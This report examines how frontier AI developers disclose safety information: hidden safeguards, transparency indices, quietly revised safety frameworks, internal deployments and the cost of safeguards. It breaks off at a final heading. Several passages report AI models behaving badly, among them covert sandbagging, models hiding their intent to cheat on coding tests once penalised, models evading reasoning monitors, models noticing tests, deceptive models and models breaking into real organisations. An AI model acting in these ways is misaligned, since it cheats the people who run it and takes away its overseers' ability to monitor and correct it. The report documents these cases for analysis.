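Mowshowitz is right that training can weaken answers without anyone noticing, and a researcher can lose a week to this whether or not it was intended. But OpenAI treated the behaviour as a fault to investigate, while Anthropic had planned something similar as a feature. Deliberate weakening also makes accidental weakening, which is already difficult to recognise, even harder to identify. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

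### When might secrecy be tolerable?

A more limited defence would allow hidden safeguards under strict conditions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* includes some that Claude Fable 5 proposed when asked for its opinion. Its answer was that a narrow, publicly announced safeguard could be defensible with firm limits on scope, independent audits of what the safeguard targets, and notice in individual cases for users whose legitimacy the company had verified. The model had searched the web and read about the controversy, so its answer is better treated as a summary of the debate than as inside knowledge. A right of appeal is an obvious addition, since any filter makes mistakes.

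None of the three hidden measures met all of these conditions.

| Condition | ChatGPT's safety router | Codex rerouting | Fable 5's original safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Partly: OpenAI announced it for acute distress but used it more widely | Yes | Yes, but only in the system card |
| Narrow scope | No | No: early checks applied to whole accounts | Yes, by Anthropic's estimate |
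| Outside audit | None known | None known | None known |
| Appeal | None announced | Yes, for users who realised what had happened | None announced |
| Notice to vetted users | Only if they asked the model | Not at first, though verification was meant to restore access | No |

The reason for secrecy was weakest for ChatGPT's router, because people in distress are not looking for gaps in a filter. A few subscribers might have reworded their messages to keep the model they liked, but that risk is minor compared with a cyberattack.

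Attackers were a real concern for OpenAI with Codex, but secrecy was a poor defence against them because anyone who checked the technical logs could see the switch. OpenAI was also planning to add notices, so it presumably didn't think the system depended on secrecy.

Anthropic had a better security argument, and its safeguard came closest to meeting the conditions. But publishing the policy also started the suspicion, which might tempt another company to say nothing. That would be risky, because users who discovered an unannounced safeguard would have even more reason to doubt everything else the company told them.

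Outsiders have little reason to trust a claim that a hidden safeguard is narrow unless someone independent can confirm it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Independent testing of a safeguard's strength is therefore possible. An auditor of a hidden safeguard would also need to examine a sample of the requests that received weakened responses and count how many were harmless, since the users would not know to complain.

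The right of appeal conflicts with secrecy, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. A company could allow appeals by telling users some weeks later that it had weakened some of their answers. The delay would make the information less useful to an attacker, but an honest researcher might already have published a result based on a weakened answer. Auditors could also correct mistakes on users' behalf, but only in the requests they sampled.

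A company can more easily tell vetted users about a hidden safety measure while keeping it secret from others. It knows who these users are and can withdraw their access if they misuse what they learn. But once it has checked who someone is, it can often give them the stronger model instead. Anthropic already does something like this through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. Hidden weakening would then mainly affect unvetted users, including students and independent researchers, who have the least chance of detecting it.

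## What do developers publish about safety, and can it be relied on?

Much of what people know about frontier models, including the news of Anthropic's silent safeguard, comes from developers' own documents. Some developers publish far more than others, and several have missed or quietly loosened their public commitments.

### How much do companies disclose?

Academic researchers have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. For the third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for 100 pieces of information about the leading models of 13 companies. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and test results, and 36 concern how people get and use the model.

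The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid a bad score but see little to gain from a good one.

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's summary of the index, lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. The lack of information about use matters most for safety, because outsiders can't work out how common misuse is without knowing what people do with a model.

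Companies are more open about tests, but the results are hard to check. Companies often don't publish the code and prompts that another laboratory would need to repeat a test. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data. A model can do well on questions it has already seen, so without this information a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

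The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025, partly because the index itself changed. The researchers rewrote the questions that year and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much work a company will do for the index.

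Some of the decline is real, though. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it prepared its own report, while Amazon, which faced the same new questions, lost two points and Google, which did too, lost six. Meta had not released a technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high score is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Only ten of the questions about the model are categorized under risks or mitigations, and IBM, which scored highest by a clear margin, is not a frontier developer.

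### Late and missing documents

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case of a developer failing to publish what it had promised. Google had accepted a G7 code of conduct that includes public reporting on what advanced systems can and can't do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises and committed to being open about its risk assessments. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card.

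On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published them. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, eleven weeks after the statement. British lawmakers scrutinised the delay, according to Stanford HAI.

Google broke its commitment in substance. People were already using the model, and a risk assessment is much less useful to a customer or an official who gets it months after the release. Google could say in its defence that it tested the model before release and eventually published everything, and that the G7 wording Fortune quotes doesn't set a deadline.

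xAI did worse. It had committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. An early draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds were gone.

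Google now publishes much more. Its safety report for a model from autumn 2026 runs to 217 pages, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's documents. Mowshowitz was glad to have them, but he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google switched between two older models in its comparisons, so that the new one always came out ahead.

### Grades for practices and policies

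The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

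Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed. Grades were lowest for preparing to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company got above a D+. Companies did better on sharing information, but two of the ten headings in that area are odd measures of it. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which measures agreement more than openness.

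The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it is difficult to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so Anthropic's grade does not reflect the silent safeguard the company announced six days later or the news, made public weeks after the cutoff, that models had broken into real companies.

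Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked only at the companies' written commitments. They scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The criteria covered finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and deciding who is in charge.

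Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies described no process for finding kinds of risk they hadn't already thought of. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying what they meant. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

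| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, information sharing | Stelling and colleagues, framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | B- | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No framework |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No framework |
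| Mistral | F | D- | No framework |

The percentages are low partly because the standard is so high. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best version of every practice from its competitors. This is a fairer target because at least one company has already accepted each of those commitments, though no company has tried to meet them all at once.

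The study has other weaknesses. A company can score well by promising a process that turns out to be useless, and the scores depend on the researchers' judgement. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

Google DeepMind does much better than Meta in the institute's index but slightly worse in the framework study. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their study's narrower focus. Meta describes in detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe, while Google relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google may well be more careful in practice, but its framework gives the public less to hold it to.

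### Commitments that change without notice

A written commitment is also less useful if the company can loosen it without anyone noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions, such as a list of changes, a blog post or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion).

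Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu took twelve of their revisions and followed each commitment from the old text to the new one. A change counted as material if it affected any of these:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who carries it out
- how firmly the company promises it
- what the company will disclose
- what happens after a bad result

Mere rewording didn't count as a material change. For each change that did count, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's explanation without comparing the two texts.

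Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its list of changes, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without saying whether the discussions would be more or less frequent, so Zhu classed the change as partly announced. The change would have counted as announced if Microsoft had written that they would be less frequent, and as silent if it had not mentioned their timing at all.

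The companies had explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left out 118. Zhu's strict measure counts both the partly announced and the omitted changes as silent, for a total of 252, or 64 percent. The lenient measure counts only the 118 omitted changes, or 30 percent.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Left out | Silent, strict measure |
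|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
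| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No explanation | No explanation | No explanation | Not calculated |

xAI is missing from the overall rates because it never explained a revision. Counting its 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Several of the changes that companies failed to announce properly were important:

- OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version, outside evaluation became something it may choose to arrange, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.
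- Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that makes AI progress much faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates, and told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The change was part of version 3.0, in which the company openly gave up its commitment to pause on its own.

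Meta once changed its framework without changing the version number. It replaced the file for version 1.1 with one that no longer covered models that match the most capable ones, only models that exceed them. Someone who had downloaded the first file would have had no reason to look for a second. But when Meta later replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, it said so plainly in its list of changes.

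Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If the new commitments count as improvements, the companies strengthened or added slightly more commitments than they weakened or removed. Zhu also classed changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. But a simple count can't determine whether the frameworks became weaker, since losing one firm promise about dangerous models could outweigh gaining ten about paperwork.

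Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear which way the commitment had moved. They typically described weakenings with words such as "adjusting" and "sharpened".

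Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to deceive. The staff who write these explanations may just be describing new work they are proud of. Either way, a reader who relies on the explanations gets too favourable a picture.

Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but left out two-thirds of the changes on the strict measure. Google DeepMind had the best result with a six-item list of 358 words. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and the one that Zhu checked showed all five material changes. It has published five redlines, but none for version 3.0, its largest revision.

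The study is good evidence that companies leave out a lot, but weaker evidence for any exact percentage. Claude models did much of the classifying, and no human other than Zhu classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models reclassified a sample and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. As Zhu rechecked disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments gives a strict rate of 49 percent.

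Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a framework and the direction of each change. California and the EU already require explanations of revisions, but a company can explain why it revised a framework without identifying everything it changed. A list would take little effort, because the company has both versions. It would also help auditors, who may otherwise treat a quietly weakened commitment as the normal standard.

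### What happens inside the company

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but they may have been using the model internally for months by then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is about models that do sensitive work for the developer itself. These models help with AI research, write training data, run safety tests and maintain the company's systems, and some are also available to the public.

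A faulty or compromised model used inside the company could distort safety research, put security holes into the company's code or corrupt the training data of its successor. Customers might then receive a model that was already flawed when it was released. Some laws already cover internal use, but they don't specify what a company should disclose about it, so Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of disclosures in four categories.

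| Category | Examples of what to disclose | What outsiders would learn | Risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, share of computing power that goes to internal models, lead over public models | How fast AI research is becoming automated | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, time that models work without human direction, share of training changes that an expert reviews | How much damage a mistake could do | Competitors learn trade secrets, and weak oversight attracts criticism |
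| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to fool the monitors, results of misalignment tests | Whether the protections work | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to get around them |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, plans for dealing with bad behaviour | Who is responsible, and whether insiders could misuse a model | The company looks bad and may stop looking for problems, or competitors use its weak rules to excuse their own |

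Charnock and colleagues think a company can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. It could also delay publication or give rough figures. These measures should work for risks to trade secrets and security. For example, Anthropic has said that staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, which gives outsiders an idea of the pace of work without revealing how the company does it.

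Embarrassment is a harder problem. Confidentiality keeps a bad finding out of the newspapers, but a regulator still sees it, so the company still has a reason not to look too closely. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding a weakness early is in the company's own interest. That is true if the weakness would eventually have caused an accident, but a manager with a release date to meet may prefer to take the chance.

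They would start with four questions that are useful to outsiders and cheap to answer:

- Which kinds of bad behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds them?
- How far are its internal models ahead of its public ones?
- What protections does it use?
- How much of the work on its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner after a major change. A regular report has an advantage over a section in a system card, because a company that released nothing for six months would still have to report on the models it was using internally. For example, OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission in May 2026. A quarterly report could have revealed this before August, if OpenAI had recognised that it was important.

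The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders can't easily check such a report. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, since regulators could use a false statement against them later. But someone would first have to discover that the statement was false, which is least likely when the only evidence is inside the company.

### What developers don't know about their own models

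Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 when it failed to publish the results, and a company can easily find out whether it has deleted a commitment. In these cases, the developer had the information. But a developer that publishes everything it knows can still mislead people, because it doesn't know what its model will do.

Some developers admit that their knowledge of the risks is limited. Google DeepMind wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said when the company released GPT-6 Astra that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor. Sam Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters."

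Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon does this much more than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much it affects the results is mixed. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its developer may publish a result in good faith that does not apply to ordinary use.

Training can also hide bad behaviour from the people doing the training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad behaviour, usually with the help of another model. Suppose a model takes a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault, and mentions this in its reasoning. If the developer penalises the mention, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by continuing to take them without mentioning them.

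OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model largely stopped stating plans to cheat, but it kept cheating and hid its intention (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

A developer that looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and could have reported it in good faith. Google says in Argon's safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz, that "we avoid training directly against our monitors". This removes one cause of the problem but doesn't make the reasoning a complete record. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often get past such monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

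This ignorance changes what outside checks can achieve. After the break-ins of summer 2026, many people wanted independent evaluators to verify developers' claims about safety. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She works for METR, one such evaluator, but was writing for herself.

Cotra argues that a claim has to be definite before anyone can verify it. An inspector could check a company's claim that human experts review 80 percent of the changes to its training code. To test Anthropic's statement that the risk from misaligned behaviour is "very low", an inspector would need to know what harm it covers, over what period, and which findings would prove it wrong. Cotra says that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions.

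Researchers also do not yet have a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company reported its score correctly and still not know whether the model was safe.

Cotra therefore wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then test a safety method on their own models. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

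Publishing more has drawbacks that Cotra only partly addresses. She accepts that investigators must leave out some commercial secrets, and says that METR did not publish its prompts or code for its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues warn that a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could also help a model avoid the monitoring.

Cotra's argument applies to claims about risk, which are the hardest to make precise, but not to every safety claim. Outsiders can already check whether a company published a model card on time, and Zhu compared old and new frameworks without needing access to any company's models.

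## Do capability, safety and public trust pull against each other?

Safety measures have a price, and in a few cases developers have published enough to estimate it.

### What safeguards cost in capability

Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Mythos 5 comes close to a controlled experiment. According to their system card (Anthropic, 2026), the two models share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Only Fable 5 has the extra classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8, so any real difference between their scores should come from these safeguards.

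Anthropic gave these scores, in percent, for tests of programming and computer use:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (hard problems in real software projects) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier problems of the same kind) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs done by typing commands) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
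| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled version) | 84–93 | Not reported | 79–88 |

The safeguards barely reduced performance on ordinary programming. They lowered the score on Terminal-Bench by 3.7 points, because the classifiers interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts and Opus 4.8 finished them instead.

That loss is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 when it does the whole test itself. Handing it a typical fifth of the attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. If the safeguards made no difference to the other attempts, the interrupted ones scored about 18 points lower than they would have with Mythos 5 (3.7 divided by 0.209). The classifiers may mostly stop tasks on which Mythos 5 has the biggest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may do badly when it takes over a half-finished task. With only 445 attempts, chance could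 also account for a point or two of the overall loss.

How much the safeguards limit a user therefore depends heavily on the user's work. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, but that figure covers all users and doesn't show how often some of them get the weaker model. In the extreme case, ProgramBench, the classifiers block the test's core task, so Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5.

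Benchmarks also don't measure some drawbacks at all. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. A business with strict confidentiality rules might be unable to agree.

Classifiers take little away from a model's usefulness, partly because they leave the dangerous ability in the model and only control who can use it. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

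The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on classifiers for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because people can download the model and run it without them. It removed cyberattack material from the training data instead. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent. This small drop in capability added little safety, since the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

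Withholding a model sacrifices much more capability. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Customers did not get whatever else the model could do. But a model that deceives its users is also a worse product, so safety and capability were not entirely opposed even in this case.

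Safety also competes with capability for staff. For an article carried by Mint, a Bloomberg columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Using LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, the firm found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, though none offered a better number. They may be right, since job titles are a poor guide to what people work on.

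### Do customers need to trust a developer?

AI companies have a commercial reason to be trustworthy if customers avoid models they do not trust. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, a column in The Business Times, argues that businesses will not hand over their data and decisions to such models. The columnist, who talks to large companies across Asia, adds that slower frontier development would not by itself persuade a chief executive to connect an AI agent to the payroll, because the executive wants to know what the agent can see and do. A company could fully satisfy that executive without knowing how to control its next model.

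Anthropic has made large sales despite low public trust in AI leaders. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). In those months the company apologised for its silent safeguard and disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations, while polls kept finding that few Americans trusted AI leaders. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale in November.

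These figures don't refute the commercial argument. Revenue might have grown even faster if people had trusted the company more, and many of the businesses paying for Claude presumably trust it for the work they give it. But a developer can evidently grow very large while most of the public distrusts its industry, so the market puts little pressure on it to address the public's worries.

Businesses can also protect themselves without trusting AI developers, an option the wider public doesn't have. Sachin Panicker of Fulcrum Digital, a software company that builds on models it does not control, told Business Standard that companies should add their own independent oversight instead of relying on a developer's safety claims.

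Greater capability can also make a model harder to trust. A model that can work for hours without supervision is valuable because nobody has to check each step, but that also means its mistakes can go unnoticed. Panicker worries more about an update that changes an agent's behavior without anyone noticing than about a dramatic accident.

### Why safety measures look self-serving

Frontier developers sell AI, warn about its dangers, and design the protections against them. Ashootosh Chand of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat told Business Standard that developers should test their own models, since they often understand them best. But he also saw a tension when the same organisation builds a technology and certifies it as safe.

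Outsiders can't easily resolve that tension by watching what a company does, because a sincere company and a cynical one would often behave alike. Both would warn about powerful models and ask for regulation, and both might refuse to help other companies build frontier models. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, at first in secret. That restriction inconveniences competitors, and it might also slow down a dangerous technology.

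Warnings are the most disputed case, because they also advertise a model's power. In June 2026, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that both companies were issuing warnings while preparing to sell shares. In September, after their chief executives called for regulation and independent testing, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to please investors before the share sales and the midterm elections.

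Some critics who take AI risks seriously dislike the warnings too. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, does fear extinction, but he thinks the companies' statements use up political will that could have led to something better. Responding to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

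The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic told investors. The company has warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. But its share sale filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, possibly giving the company a competitive advantage. By September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions.

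The two statements are consistent, since the same process can endanger the public and enrich shareholders. The filing doesn't show that the warning was insincere, but it does show that Anthropic expects to profit from the process it warns about. The company's judgement of how far to take that process therefore deserves more scrutiny than a disinterested scientist's would.

There is also evidence against the marketing explanation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private (his posts appear in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to be stronger in public than in private. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025)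 also judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern, though he quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks the staff are sincere but the company still benefits from presenting itself as the one working on safety.

### Do restrictions protect the biggest companies?

A related criticism is that safety rules keep smaller companies out of the market. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Dario Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had called for a transparency standard that would cover the company too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. That October, David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory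 capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control.

Amodei replied that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, was written to affect only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports. This is a good answer to the charge that the law would burden start-ups, but it doesn't address Rolfes's argument about a "moat" that needs no law. In his view, the biggest developers can attract investors, chipmakers and suppliers of computing power by looking like the safest choice, and smaller companies then struggle to grow.

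The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic resists strong rules. Its examples include the RAISE Act in New York and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Exame found the record more mixed. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it.

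Both accusations could be true if, as the center alleges, Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists rules that would change its plans. SB 53 fits that description fairly well, since Anthropic had already voluntarily published a safety framework. Supporting it is therefore weaker evidence of good faith than supporting a rule that would change the company's plans. Anthropic's lukewarm approval of SB 1047 is harder to classify.

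### Does a careful developer raise standards for everyone?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) explains their argument that leading on safety requires working with the most advanced models, and therefore building them. The founders also hoped that good practice would spread. If one leading developer adopts a safety policy, others may copy it to avoid looking careless, and lawmakers may then make it compulsory. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

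The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the main test of the idea. Reviewing the policy after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the principles behind such policies had helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, agrees that company frameworks became a foundation for these laws.

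Anthropic did have influence here, but it can't take all the credit, because governments were asking for safety frameworks in the same period, including at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Frameworks that look alike can also differ greatly in substance. Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' frameworks low scores, which suggests that companies copied the format more readily than the demanding parts.

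The most demanding part of Anthropic's own policy did not last. The original version required the company to stop training more powerful models for a time if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, in wording preserved by PC Gamer. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped that commitment. It gave three main reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.
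- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements planned for future models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest level of protection against theft of a model's weights "currently not possible".

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" as well as the lack of regulation as reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. In the new policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

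Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to setting safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. According to Exame, it will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Time that the change was not a U-turn.

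His description is hard to accept for the promise to pause. Such a promise is useful to outsiders because it applies even when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not stop. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly and before reaching the levels in question. It also rejected the easier option of keeping the promise but defining the future requirements so loosely that it would always meet them. But outsiders who relied on the old commitment learned that the company could withdraw it when circumstances became difficult, and they will reasonably trust its new commitments less.

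The argument about a lone pause also depends on how competitors would respond, which is hard to establish. If Anthropic stopped, they might carry on at the same speed, with no careful developer in the lead. Or they might slow down a little, because competition from Claude is part of what drives their pace.

If good policies spread by example, bad ones can too. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some close observers now considered every developer's safety commitments worthless. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he wrote. The race to the top seems to have worked best for publishing policies and building filters, which a company can do alone without falling behind, and worst for stopping development, since Anthropic would have lost its position.

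### Two resignations

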